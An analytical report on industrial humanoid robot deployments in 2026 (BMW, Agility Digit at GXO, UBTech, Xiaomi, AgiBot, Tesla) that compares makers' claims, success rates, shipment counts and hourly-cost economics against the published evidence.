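In August 2026 Ulrich Wieland, BMW's vice president for logistics at the plant, told the New York Times that the robots were "still slower than humans" but that development was moving quickly. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* reprinted the remark. Wieland did not say how much slower they were. Low speed matters less in sequencing than in loading a welding fixture, because workers can fill trolleys ahead of time and a second robot can fill another alongside. It still raises the cost, since a robot working at half a person's speed has to cost less than half as much per hour as a person to compete.

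Ben Armstrong, who directs the Industrial Performance Center at MIT, told the same newspaper that a humanoid can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs more cheaply. This criticism fits the body-shop job, in which the robot put the same three parts on the same fixture thousands of times. It is weaker for sequencing, where the parts vary and the robot has to move a cart. Figure argues that fixed automation cannot do that work, but a two-armed robot on wheels might. General Motors is testing collaborative robots with arms and hands but no legs, according to Carscoops, while Hyundai plans to use its own legged humanoids to organise parts for assembly workers.

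### BMW's trial of a wheeled humanoid in Leipzig

In its first humanoid project in Europe, BMW is testing AEON, a humanoid on wheels, at its plant in Leipzig, Germany. The robot is made by Hexagon, which has long supplied BMW with sensors and software. Arnaud Robert, who heads Hexagon's robotics division, said at BMW's launch event in Munich that wheels had proved by far the most efficient in energy use and speed over distance. BMWBLOG, which attended the event, reported that AEON has a top speed of 2.5 metres per second and can swap its own battery in 23 seconds. Because the swap is so fast, one AEON could in principle cover a shift that takes two Figure robots.

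BMW Group first evaluated the robot on paper and in a laboratory, then tested it in the plant in December 2025. It planned a longer test from April 2026 and a pilot from the summer. By June BMW had started the pilot, in battery assembly and component production, according to dpa-AFX's *BMW erprobt humanoide Roboter in Produktion* (2026). That month *Einmal beibringen, überall können*, in the German trade magazine Autohaus, reported that BMW was already preparing for wider use. BMW planned to use two robots, each with its own job, and expected both to be in production by the end of the year. Workers who assemble high-voltage batteries wear cumbersome protective gear, so there is a case for automating the job even if the robot is slow.

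The Leipzig project also gives some idea of how much training a new task needs. Robert said about 20 teleoperated demonstrations were enough for AEON to learn to work by itself. BMW's engineers recorded about 2,000 demonstrations for a single task, picking parts out of a bin, and then trained a model overnight. Neither figure came with a success rate, so they are hard to compare, but a customer would be wise to plan for the larger one. Still, a BMW engineer said conventional automation would have taken much longer than a week.

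BMW does not expect humanoids to take over work on its moving assembly lines soon. Those lines finish a car every 55 to 56 seconds, and workers climb into the cars while the line is moving. Asked at the Munich event whether robots could ever keep pace there, a BMW representative said of a robot jumping into a moving car to fit parts, "I cannot see this in the near future."

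## Agility's Digit in warehouses and parts plants

Digit, a legged humanoid from Agility Robotics, has carried plastic totes for a paying customer since 2024, a much simpler job than fitting parts inside a moving car. Agility grew out of a laboratory at Oregon State University in 2015. It had to publish its accounts to join the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026, while Figure and most other American humanoid makers are private and don't publish theirs. Digit is therefore the best American case for comparing what a maker says about its robots with what customers pay for them.

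### The job at GXO

GXO Logistics, which runs warehouses for other companies and has about 150,000 employees, piloted Digit in late 2023. In June 2024 it signed a multi-year contract to use the robot at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, that handles goods for the clothing brand Spanx. GXO (2024) called this the first formal commercial deployment of humanoids. GXO rents the robots for a periodic fee that includes software and maintenance, an arrangement known as robots-as-a-service.

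At Flowery Branch, wheeled mobile robots bring the totes to Digit, which lifts them off and places them on a conveyor. Engineers set up the job with a program called Agility Arc, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). They map the building and define the workflow, and Arc then coordinates each handover from mobile robot to Digit to conveyor. Staff also use Arc to manage the robots day to day and trace faults.

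To lift a tote, Digit has to find it, grip it and keep its balance as the weight comes onto its arms. For this, Agility combines conventional control software, demonstrations by people operating the robot remotely, and reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries out movements and is adjusted according to a score. Much of this trial and error takes place in simulation, with tens of thousands of scenes running in parallel.

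Digit works in a structured setting. Totes come in standard sizes, and the mobile robots and the conveyor fix the points where Digit picks them up and puts them down. GXO had already automated the steps before and after this one, and Digit automated the step between them.

### Robots at each customer

Digit's customers have only a few robots each. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) compared the customers' own statements with slides that Agility showed investors in October 2026:

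| Customer | Number of Digits | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| GXO, Georgia | 3 | Agility's slides |
| Schaeffler, plants in the United States | 3 | Schaeffler, December 2025 and July 2026 |
| Schaeffler, plants in the United States | 8 | Agility's slides |
| Toyota Motor Manufacturing Canada | 7 under contract, with 3 going in | Press reports, April 2026 |

Schaeffler is a German maker of bearings and car parts. The five extra robots may have arrived between July and October, or Agility may have counted robots that were not yet working. Toyota's Canadian subsidiary signed its rental contract after a pilot.

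These three customers have between 9 and 18 robots, depending on which figures are right. The other companies on Agility's list are at an earlier stage. The online retailer Mercado Libre has agreed to use Digit at a warehouse in San Antonio, Texas, and AGCO, which makes farm machinery, plans a pilot in 2027. Three manufacturers that Agility has not named are paying it to develop uses for the robot. Amazon, an investor in Agility, announced tests with empty totes in 2023.

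It is also unclear whether Digit is already at all nine of Agility's customer sites. Crowe (2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*) reported that it was, but Nexithon Technologies described the nine as "committed" facilities, which might include some still waiting for robots. Agility aims to have up to 25 sites by the end of 2027.

### Totes, hours and accuracy

GXO has confirmed that Digit moved more than 100,000 totes at Flowery Branch, and it is the only Digit customer publicly linked to a figure for work done. The robots passed that total in November 2025, about 17 months after the contract began, according to 钛媒体's *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026), a Chinese analysis of Agility's finances. That is about 196 totes a day, or 275 if the site worked five days a week. 钛媒体 estimated that an experienced warehouse worker moves several dozen totes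 an hour, or several hundred a shift. By that estimate, all the robots at the site together did roughly one person's daily work.

The average does not show how fast a Digit works. GXO and Agility have not published how many robots moved the totes or how many hours they ran. The mobile robots may have brought too few totes to keep Digit busy, much as the welding line at BMW may have left Figure's robots waiting. The robots probably moved fewer totes in the first months than later on. In October 2026, eleven months after they reached 100,000 totes, GXO was still giving the total as "more than 100,000", so the current pace could be much higher.

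Agility also reports more than 65,000 hours of operation. That total covers all its customer sites and may include trials and practice, so dividing the totes by the hours would give a meaningless rate. The hours cannot all come from Flowery Branch, because three robots running day and night from the signing of the contract until Agility's filing in September 2026 would have logged only about 57,500.

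The third published figure is Digit's accuracy at GXO, about 98 per cent "while on-task". If this means that Digit handled 98 per cent of totes correctly, it failed with about 2,000 of the first 100,000, or roughly four a day. If a person needed five minutes to sort out each one, that would take 20 minutes a day, about 4 per cent of an eight-hour shift, and would cost little. But if a worker had to stay near the robots all day in case one stopped, the saving would disappear, because the robots did only about one person's work each day.

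The phrase "while on-task" probably also excludes time when a robot was charging, waiting or out of order. Nexithon Technologies listed four figures that no company has published: totes per robot per hour, hours worked per robot, uptime, and the share of tasks that need a person. A buyer needs all four to judge whether a robot pays for itself.

### Agility's accounts

Agility went public by merging with Churchill Capital Corp XI, a shell company that had raised money from investors to buy a private business. Crowe reported from the merger's S-4, a required filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, that Agility had net sales of $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million, and used about $100 million in cash.

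In *Agility Robotics*, written for the investment firm Dynamo, Sankar (2026) analysed the filing and found that 87 per cent of the $1.8 million in sales came from robots that customers bought outright rather than rented. Nearly two-thirds of sales came from parties with ties to Agility. One investor, which Agility did not name, ordered five robots for $210,000 each. An investor may buy robots to help a company it partly owns, so these sales are weak evidence of demand.

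Rent was part of services revenue of $213,349 for the year, which also included training, software support and other work. Agility's list price for the next model, Digit 5, is $8,500 a month. At that price, three robots at GXO alone would have brought in $306,000 over a year. GXO must have had fewer robots for part of the year, or paid less for the older model, Digit 4. A low rent would be normal for an early customer, but it would mean the GXO contract does not show what a warehouse will pay at full price.

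Agility's revenue then fell to $174,362 in the first half of 2026, and it sold no robots. According to 易 (2026), in *美国版宇树，亏麻了*, revenue was about 72 per cent lower than in the same months of 2025, and the net loss reached about $362 million. Much of that loss was payment in shares, which uses no cash, so the $86 million Agility spent on operations in those six months is a better guide to its running costs.

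The listing raised about $465 million before expenses. Of this, $164 million came from the shell company, $201 million from a group of investors led by the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, and $100 million from an earlier funding round, according to *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker* (Rojas, 2026). Agility had hoped for more than $620 million, but many of the shell company's shareholders took their money back. At the spending rate of early 2026, $465 million would last a little under three years, not counting the cost of building robots to rent out.

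Agility's largest order could make that cost considerable. One customer has agreed to rent 1,000 Digit 5s for three years for more than $300 million, or about $100,000 per robot per year, which is close to the list price. The order depends on Agility meeting contractual milestones and delivering certain features and specifications. Nexithon Technologies noted that the customer is a related party. The customer will also receive warrants (rights to buy Agility's shares) as the robots go into service. Agility will deduct the value of the warrants from its sales, so the rent it reports will be lower than the list price.

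Agility had built about ten Digit 5s by the time of its listing. The components of one robot cost about $150,000, so Agility would have to spend $150 million on components for a fleet of 1,000 before rent covered the cost. Sankar calculated that a rented robot takes about 21 months to earn back its components. Over five years, the working life Agility assumes, the robot would bring in $535,000 and cost $240,000 to build, install and maintain. If a customer left after three years and nobody else rented the robot, the surplus would shrink from $295,000 to about $121,000. Agility expects components to fall to $75,000 per robot when it makes 1,000 a year and $30,000 when it makes 10,000, and its projections to 2035 depend on such savings.

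### The cost of an hour's work

Sankar worked out that renting Digit for $8,500 a month comes to about $49 an hour if it works one shift, five days a week. The median US wage for people who move goods by hand was about $18.38 an hour in May 2025, and payroll taxes and benefits, or an agency's fee, raise the employer's cost to $24 to $28. Digit's hourly cost falls to that level at about 330 hours a month, or roughly two shifts a day.

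That comparison assumes Digit works as fast as a person. If it doesn't, the customer has to rent it for more hours to get the same work done:

cost per human-equivalent hour = monthly rent ÷ (hours worked per month × relative speed)

Relative speed is the robot's throughput divided by a person's. At a relative speed of 0.5, the robot takes two hours to do one hour of a person's work. The table applies the formula to a rent of $8,500. The speeds are illustrative because Agility has not published Digit's.

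| Hours worked per month | Human speed | Three-quarters speed | Half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 (one shift, five days a week) | $49 | $66 | $98 |
| 347 (two shifts, five days a week) | $24 | $33 | $49 |
| 608 (20 hours a day, every day) | $14 | $19 | $28 |
| 730 (without a break) | $12 | $16 | $23 |

With labour at $26 an hour, a Digit working at half human speed breaks even at about 650 hours a month, out of a possible 730. Agility expects Digit 5 to run for 90 minutes, recharge in nine and do more than 20 hours of productive work a day. At 20 hours a day, or 608 a month, a half-speed Digit would still cost slightly more than a person. It would need to reach about 54 per cent of human speed to break even, or about 94 per cent in a warehouse that runs two shifts on weekdays.

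The result also depends on the wage. Agility's finance chief used a labour cost of $30.50 an hour in a presentation to investors in October 2026. At that cost, a half-speed Digit breaks even at about 560 hours, within the range that Agility expects of Digit 5. 钛媒体 objected that Agility had compared the hourly costs of the robot and a person without allowing for speed. By its calculation, Digit costs less than half as much per hour as a person, but if it did only a fifth as much work, each tote would cost about 2.3 times as much to move.

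Some costs are missing from the formula. Agility charges $25,000 to install each robot, which adds nearly $700 a month over a three-year contract. If a worker earning $26 an hour also has to spend six minutes helping the robot for every hour it runs, that adds $2.60 to the cost of each robot hour. If the robot works at half human speed, it adds $5.20 to each human-equivalent hour.

The warehouse must also have enough work to keep the robot busy. A site that runs two shifts before Christmas may run one in February, but the robot's rent stays the same. Temporary workers cost nothing once they stop coming in, so a rented robot suits steady work better than seasonal work.

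### Returns at GXO

Nexithon Technologies, citing Forbes, reported that Patrick Kelleher, GXO's chief executive, said the company had not yet earned a return on its humanoids, including Digit, and expected one in a couple of years. His account is stronger evidence than a robot maker's cost model, because GXO knows its own wages, the hours the robots work and how often staff have to help them. GXO also has little reason to understate the success of a project it has publicised.

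Despite this, GXO plans to use Digit at two more warehouses from early 2027, in Statesville, North Carolina, and Lebanon, Tennessee, according to EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026). Both will begin with Digit 4 and move to Digit 5 when it goes on sale. A repeat order after two years of use suggests that the robots work reliably enough for GXO to continue. But a company can also expand a loss-making trial to learn from it, and with three robots in Georgia the cost to GXO is small.

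Kelleher also has reasons beyond hourly cost for wanting humanoids. He told Brady (2026), in *Better robot hands, not Olympic-level humanoids, are what businesses really need*, that a quarter of warehouse staff leave each year and that GXO cannot find enough workers. He said he did not intend to replace GXO's employees. If a shift is short of people, the robot's cost should be compared with the cost of overtime or late orders, which may be well above $26 an hour. Kelleher named hands as one of the main things to improve, since GXO's ideal robot could both unload a truck and sort lipsticks.

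### Fences and falls

Agility says its Digit robots have worked apart from people, inside safeguarded workcells that protect employees from the robots' movements and from the risk that one falls over. In these cells, Digit competes with fixed arms and wheeled robots that can also lift a tote onto a conveyor. Its remaining advantage is that a customer may be able to move it to another job with fewer changes to the building.

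A legged robot falls when it loses power. Digit 5 stands about 1.81 metres tall and weighs 129 kilograms. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, a fall releases about 1,100 joules, the same energy as dropping a 23-kilogram tote from five metres. The robot could land anywhere within about two metres of where it stood, or further away if it was walking or holding a load.

Agility has designed Digit 5 to work closer to people. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) covered its launch in September. The robot will detect people nearby and warn them with lights and sounds. A separate safety controller will make it steer around a person, stop, or sit down. A seated robot can lose power without falling far, but Digit needs power to sit, so this does not help if the battery or a leg motor fails while it is standing. Agility describes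 sharing a workspace with people as a goal for Digit 5, which will reach its first customers in the first half of 2027.

The safety standards for robot arms and collaborative robots include no test for a machine that has to balance. ISO revised the main one, ISO 10218, in 2025, but wrote it for machines that stay where they are when the power goes off. The planned standard for robots that need active control to stay upright, ISO 25785-1, was unfinished when McKinsey reviewed the rules.

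Until ISO finishes that standard, a customer that wants legged robots working among its staff has to make its own case that they are safe, and a fence is much easier to justify to an insurer or inspector. Fences add to the cost because they take up floor space and because the robot works fewer hours when people have to stop it before entering.

### Apollo at GXO

GXO also rents robots from Reflex Robotics, and Kelleher told Brady in August 2026 that GXO was running pilots with five humanoid makers. According to FreightWaves' *AI Data Center Demand to TRIPLE by 2030*, he said GXO had completed more than 45 humanoid pilots. GXO's only published total for humanoid work is still the one from Flowery Branch, so few of the pilots seem to have led to lasting deployments.

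In November 2026 GXO signed a letter of intent with Apptronik, a Texas company which makes the humanoid Apollo. The two companies will begin joint trials in working warehouses in 2027, with tasks that include picking, packing, sorting and moving totes, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). If the robots meet agreed targets for productivity and safety, GXO plans to rent up to 1,000 of them over four years, starting in North America in late 2027. The companies have not published the targets. Even 1,000 robots would equal less than 1 per cent of GXO's workforce.

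Apollo reached 96 per cent of the human rate in warehouse tests such as kitting (collecting the items for one order or product), according to 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026). The report does not give the length of the tests or the amount of human help. If Apollo kept up that pace for a whole shift and cost the same as Digit 5, it would break even with labour at $26 an hour when used for about 340 hours a month, which two shifts would cover. Short tests miss most of the stops and failures that lower a robot's output over a month, and the 2027 trials will be the first chance to measure them.

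## Humanoids in Chinese factories

UBTech, a robot maker in Shenzhen, has given a much lower productivity figure than Apollo's 96 per cent. In January 2026 its chief brand officer, Michael Tam, told the Financial Times that the company's legged Walker S2 was 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a person. The figure applied only to certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and quality control, according to *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer*, The Irish Times' reprint of the interview. Robot makers seldom compare their machines with people, and an unflattering comparison is easier to believe, but Tam did not explain how UBTech had measured productivity.

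### UBTech's Walker and Cruzr robots

At 40 per cent of a person's pace, a robot needs 20 hours to do eight hours of human work. The Walker S2 changes its own battery and can run almost continuously, so one robot could in principle do one person's daily work, provided the factory has work for it at night and someone is there to deal with its failures. UBTech aims to reach 80 per cent of human productivity by 2027, which would let a robot do two eight-hour shifts' work in 20 hours. Kelvin Lau, an analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets, thought 80 per cent might be enough for factories because robots need no breaks or holidays.

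Tam also said that a person had to change the robot's hand when it moved to a different task. This weakens the case for humanoids as machines that can switch between jobs. UBTech hoped to develop a multifunctional hand during 2026.

UBTech has placed robots with many well-known manufacturers, but little is known about what they achieve there. The *Humanoid Real-Work Evidence Tracker*, which the market-research firm New Market Pitch compiled up to April 2026, lists "dozens" of the earlier Walker S1 handling and sorting parts at a plant of the carmaker Zeekr. It also lists trials at BYD and at Audi-FAW, where the robot looked for leaks in air-conditioning systems. The firm rated the evidence for all three as weak because most of it came from UBTech and no outsider had checked the number of robots or their hours. *UBTech*, a note by the German China-research institute MERICS, describes the company's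 partnerships with large technology firms as pilots and concept tests. Airbus, which agreed to buy Walker S2s, called its project "a very early concept testing phase". Tam said manufacturers were ordering robots partly because they feared falling behind competitors, so the orders are weak evidence that the robots pay for themselves.

On 29 November 2026 UBTech launched the Walker S3, which also walks on legs. According to 快科技's *优必选发布全新一代人形机器人Walker S3* (2026), it weighs 59.3 kilograms, about 10 less than the previous model, and works for up to eight hours on a charge. That is at least twice as long as most humanoids that McKinsey reviewed. Its two batteries can be swapped in 30 seconds while the robot stays on. UBTech also reported a 38 per cent gain in "deployment efficiency" and a 76 per cent cut in repair time compared with older robots. Neither 快科技 nor TechNode's *UBTech unveils Walker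 S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026) compares the S3's output with a person's, so it is unclear how far UBTech has moved towards 80 per cent of a person's output.

UBTech's most specific speed figure comes from a wheeled robot at a trade fair. At the World Robot Conference in August 2026, the company set up near copies of its customers' production lines, according to 机器之心's *2026 WRC：人形机器人告别跳舞炫技，进入「真干活」* (2026). One robot carried full bins to a conveyor, and another picked cosmetics boxes out of them at nearly 1,100 an hour. In a second display, two wheeled Cruzr S2 robots loaded and unloaded sheet-metal panels more than a metre long, with a positioning error below 1 millimetre. Figure's robots at BMW had to meet a tolerance of 5 millimetres.

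UBTech did not publish how often the robots failed at the fair. Jiao Jichao, a vice-president, said success rates could exceed 99 per cent, or even 99.5 per cent, if a robot coped well enough with disturbances. At 1,100 items an hour, a 99 per cent success rate means 11 failures an hour. Jiao expected humanoids to work alongside existing automation rather than simply replace it.

### Xiaomi's car plant

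Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, tests humanoids in its own car plant. New Market Pitch reports that in March 2026 two of them fitted self-tapping nuts for three hours, kept to the line's cycle time of 76 seconds and succeeded in 90.2 per cent of cycles. That is about 14 failures in about 142 cycles. Xiaomi counted a cycle as successful only if the nuts on both sides of the part were fitted correctly. If the two sides fail independently, each succeeded about 95 per cent of the time.

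By July the success rate at the nut station had risen to 98 per cent, one percentage point below that of human workers, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). TechNode did not report the number of attempts. If the test again lasted three hours, a 98 per cent success rate would mean about three failures and 99 per cent would mean one or two, so chance could easily hide the difference. Parolari (2026), in *Xiaomi ha convertido su fábrica de coches eléctricos en una escuela*, pointed out that the 98 per cent applied to a single task and that people still had to intervene.

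By July, Xiaomi's robots had also learned to put side covers for the centre console into a rack in the right order and to fold empty parts bins, each with a success rate of 90 per cent. The covers are long and flexible, so they bend in the hand and catch on the slots. *小米机器人亮出4个月“实习成绩单”* (辛, 2026) reports that the robot senses the resistance when a cover jams, adjusts its hand and tries again. It also rests a hand on the edge of the bin to keep its balance when it reaches for a distant cover, which suggests that it stands on legs. Xiaomi supported these results with an uncut 15-minute video.

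In November Xiaomi announced that its robots had worked at the cover station for eight hours and met its production needs for the whole day, according to 凤凰网科技's *小米机器人进厂完成8小时长时作业 具身基座模型启动试运营* (2026). In 易's account, automated vehicles brought bins of covers to two humanoids, which placed the covers in the rack. When one humanoid's battery ran low, it went to charge and the other carried on. A small wheeled robot cleared up parts the humanoids dropped. The plant's production software automatically sent full carts away and brought empty ones. Safety staff stood by but did not have to step in.

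This is a better test than the one in March because it lasted a full shift and involved soft parts. The robots failed with one cover in ten in July, so either their success rate had improved a great deal or they must have corrected almost all of their failures themselves. But Xiaomi's announcement did not include the success rate, the number of covers or the time each one took. The robots kept up with the station that day, but if the station had slack, they could have done so while working slowly. The video also runs at 10 to 100 times normal speed, so a pause or a correction would be hard to spot. Qué!'s *Los robots humanoides de Xiaomi ya trabajan 8 horas seguidas* (2026) noted doubts about how much of the work in the video was autonomous.

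Xiaomi's robots have learned only a small part of the work in the plant. To train a new robot hand, the company recorded and analysed 1,827 of the 2,579 standard work procedures in 16 sections of its final assembly shop, according to 易. It has published results for three stations. One station may cover several procedures, but people still do most of the 2,579. Other Chinese carmakers, including SAIC, Chery, XPeng, NIO and Changan, are also bringing humanoids into their plants, according to IT之家's *小米机器人首次完成汽车工厂8小时产线级作业验证* (2026). IT之家 expects that humanoids will not be able to do wire harness work or cockpit assembly in the short term. Carmakers elsewhere have also failed to automate these jobs.

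### AgiBot's G2 in electronics and seat-belt plants

AgiBot, a three-year-old company in Shanghai, makes the G2, a humanoid on wheels. Its best-known factory trial is at Longcheer Technology, which makes tablet computers in Nanchang. Eight AgiBot robots worked day and night on a production line there from 23 to 28 June 2026, loading, unloading and moving material, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026).

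Reports of the G2's work at Longcheer give two success rates, 99.9 per cent over 140 hours and 100 per cent in June, which seem to measure different things. The 100 per cent in the Shanghai government's account is for telling good units from faulty ones, and the 99.9 per cent is probably for the whole handling task. Six full days come to 144 hours, so both figures may describe the same run.

Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), which gives the G2's maker as PIABOT Robotics, reported that the robot completed 2,283 tasks without an error in an eight-hour trial at a large electronics manufacturer. That is one task every 12.6 seconds. A robot with a true success rate of 99.9 per cent would complete that many tasks without a failure about one time in ten, so the trial does not show that the G2 never fails. At the same pace, eight robots with a 99.9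 per cent success rate would together have a failure about every 26 minutes. One technician could probably handle that, but the line could not run without any staff.

The G2 has also beaten a person's time on one task, cutting screw threads in aluminium seat-belt parts on a car safety equipment line. A worker took about 18 seconds per cycle and the robot took as little as 12.9, according to Xinhua. If it kept up its best time, the robot would make 279 parts an hour, 40 per cent more than the worker's 200. Xinhua put the improvement at roughly a third and did not report how long the robot kept up its best time.

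Tapping suits a robot much better than most assembly work does, because the parts are rigid and identical. A conventional arm that holds each part in place could probably do the job too, so the result shows that a humanoid can be fast in a structured setting, but not that its human shape made it faster. It also shows that UBTech's figure of 30 to 50 per cent is a poor guide to any particular job, because relative speed varies so much with the task.

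### Aitu's fabric robots

Clothing factories are a harder test, because fabric is limp and slippery. Aitu, a sewing-technology company in Zhejiang province, is trying out robots at the garment makers Sunrise, Eifini and Chenfeng. Xinhua calls them humanoids but does not say whether they have legs or wheels. The robots separate two pieces of cloth, lift one, lay it flat and line it up for a sewing machine. They also load pocket-attaching machines and presses that bond layers of fabric. Lou Lingtong, Aitu's general manager, compared handling fabric to picking up tofu, because too much force deforms it and too little lets it slip.

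Aitu reported a success rate of 97 per cent in separating the pieces, and said that more than 98 per cent of the resulting sewing met quality standards. At those rates, about 95 of every 100 attempts end in an acceptable seam without help. The figures apply to one type of product and one fabric. A clothing factory may change fabrics many times a year, and a robot trained on one material may perform worse on another.

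Aitu, the robot's maker, estimates that a robot would pay for itself in about 18 months at its current efficiency. This is a forecast rather than a customer's result, and it depends on how often the fabric changes. If each change stopped the robot for two weeks of retraining and a factory made six changes a year, the robot would lose nearly a quarter of its working time and take almost two years to pay for itself. Garment makers may still want it because, according to Lou, more workers leave the industry each year than robots replace.

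### From one station to a whole line

Nearly all of these results describe single stations, and a line needs many stations to work at once. Xiaomi's nut station would run about 379 cycles in an eight-hour shift. At a 98 per cent success rate, it would fail seven or eight times. A person succeeding 99 per cent of the time would fail about four times. A line with 20 such robot stations would have about 150 failures a shift, compared with about 75 if people did the work, and someone would have to deal with each one before the car moved out of reach. Lou told Xinhua that humanoids can perform individual processes well but cannot yet run a whole production flow without people.

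AgiBot's first workstation took about four months to start operating, while copies took one to two weeks, according to the Shanghai government. Copying helps a company with many identical lines, such as an electronics manufacturer, but a car plant has many different stations. If each new task took four months, one team would need nearly 17 years to set up 50 stations. More teams would shorten that, and experience should too. Xiaomi's robots learned two further tasks in about four months, but with a success rate of only 90 per cent.

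In most of these trials, a robot's hands matter more than how it moves around. The G2 and Cruzr robots have wheels, and they handled parts to within a millimetre at flat, prepared workstations. Legs might be more useful in the trials that UBTech has in mind for the Walker S3 in mines and energy plants, where the robot would have to step over obstacles.

### The number of humanoids shipped

Research firms agree that humanoid shipments rose very quickly in 2026, but their estimates of the total differ. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) compared three estimates for the first half of the year, and *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reported a fourth, from the research firm IDC.

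| Estimate by | Makers covered | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | Worldwide | 19,100 | ChinaTechNews |
| Counterpoint Research | Worldwide | Over 22,000 | ChinaTechNews |
| IDC | Worldwide | Nearly 25,000 | Koetsier |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, a Chinese industry group | China only | Over 30,000 | ChinaTechNews |

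The Chinese alliance counted more robots from China alone than any of the research firms counted worldwide. It may use a broader definition, and an industry group has some reason to report high numbers. IDC put China's share of shipments at 95 per cent, so the vast majority of the robots in this table are Chinese. IDC's growth figure of 432 per cent implies about 4,700 shipments in the first half of 2025, and Counterpoint's figure of nearly 300 per cent implies about 5,500.

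Counterpoint then counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the third quarter, bringing its total for the year so far to over 38,000, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). That total is nearly three times Omdia's estimate for the whole of 2025.

Makers' own targets are much higher. AgiBot had built 15,000 robots by June 2026 and expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 during the year. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites Counterpoint's count, in which AgiBot's share of shipments fell from 43 per cent in the first half to 28.8 per cent in the third quarter. At those shares, it would have shipped about 14,000 robots in the first nine months. To reach even 40,000, it would have to ship about 26,000 in the last quarter, far more than all makers shipped in the third. UBTech aimed to make 10,000 factory humanoids in 2026, after delivering 500 in 2025,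 but its new plant, which can make 10,000 a year, opened only in August.

### Where the robots go

Most humanoids do not go to factories. In 2025 Chinese companies received orders worth more than 2 billion yuan ($295 million), many of them from state-owned enterprises that wanted robots for power plants, data centres or entertainment (Morgan Stanley, cited in Chan, 2026, *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year*). Company and university laboratories also buy humanoids for research. Marco Wang, of the research firm Interact Analysis, said that most deployments in China were in government-sponsored research centres and showed nothing about commercial use.

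Price also explains some of the demand. Some Chinese humanoids cost less than $6,000, while Morgan Stanley put the 2025 average at $46,000. New Market Pitch describes the cheapest models, from the Chinese company Unitree, as research toys. Shipment totals include such robots alongside ones that can lift parts for a whole shift. Unitree and AgiBot each shipped more than 5,000 of the roughly 13,000 humanoids sold in 2025, according to Omdia's figures in Chan's article.

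Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, reported that factories were becoming more important in the first half of 2026, but Counterpoint attributed most third-quarter growth to robots that serve the public in parks, shops and other venues. Both could be true if industrial shipments grew but shipments to public venues grew faster.

Nobody has published a reliable count of humanoids that do regular factory work. New Market Pitch put the number of working humanoids in the low hundreds worldwide in April 2026, or about 2 per cent of all those shipped in 2025. UBTech delivered 500 factory robots in 2025, which suggests a higher number, but a delivered robot may be in training, on display or waiting for a task. The trials with published results involve only two humanoids at Xiaomi's cover station and eight at Longcheer.

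The total has probably risen since April. But even if 3,000 humanoids were doing factory work by the end of September, they would make up only about 6 per cent of the roughly 51,000 shipped since the start of 2025.

### The state deployment programme

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the regulator of state-owned companies have started a programme to train humanoids and other AI-controlled robots in real settings. According to Xinhua, the programme aims to move them from testing into actual operation and to build "deployment capacity at the 10,000-unit scale" by the end of 2026.

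The target's wording is ambiguous. Ten thousand robots would be a small target for shipments, since makers shipped several times that many in the first nine months of the year. It would be a very ambitious target for robots at work in factories, perhaps 30 to 50 times New Market Pitch's estimate for the whole world in April. "Capacity" might also mean only that companies could install that many robots if customers wanted them.

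Xinhua's July 2026 report does not include the number of robots the programme had put to work, but it describes training centres that Chinese cities were setting up with similar aims. One in Cixi, a manufacturing city in Zhejiang, opened in May with 40 robots and mock-ups of workplaces from nine local industries. It should eventually provide more than 90 hours of useful training a day, or only about two and a quarter hours per robot. Hangzhou is building a national pilot base that connects robot makers, AI developers and factories.

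These centres help with the shortage of training recordings, but less with the shortage of profitable jobs for the robots. Zhan Kun, AgiBot's head of supply chain, said the main obstacle to large-scale adoption was finding enough commercially viable uses, not manufacturing capacity. China had more than 140 humanoid makers in 2025, and the government warned that year of a bubble in the industry. State-owned companies can help meet a deployment target by ordering robots for policy reasons, so reaching 10,000 would be weak evidence that private factories find them worth the money.

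## Tesla's Optimus and Hyundai's Atlas

Figure, Agility and UBTech sell or rent humanoids to other companies, while Tesla and Hyundai Motor Group plan to build humanoids and use them in their own car plants first. Tesla and Hyundai don't have to persuade an outside buyer that the robots pay for themselves, so robots at work in their plants will be weaker evidence of value than repeat orders from customers such as GXO.

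### Tesla's targets for Optimus

Optimus is a legged humanoid robot. Tesla has met some of its dates for starting production, but it fell far short of the early forecasts of robots at work. The targets below come from Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026), techyes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings*, Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026) and Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026).

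| Target | Set in | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of robots working in Tesla's factories by the end of 2025 | Early 2025 | Missed. One estimate put all robots built before the new production line at a few hundred |
| Production on the new line before the end of 2026 | January 2026 | Met. Tesla reported early production in October |
| Production on the new line from late July or August 2026 | April 2026 | Tesla was still installing the line in late July |
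| Sales to the public in 2027 | January 2026 | Musk expects to supply other companies around the end of 2027, and homes later |
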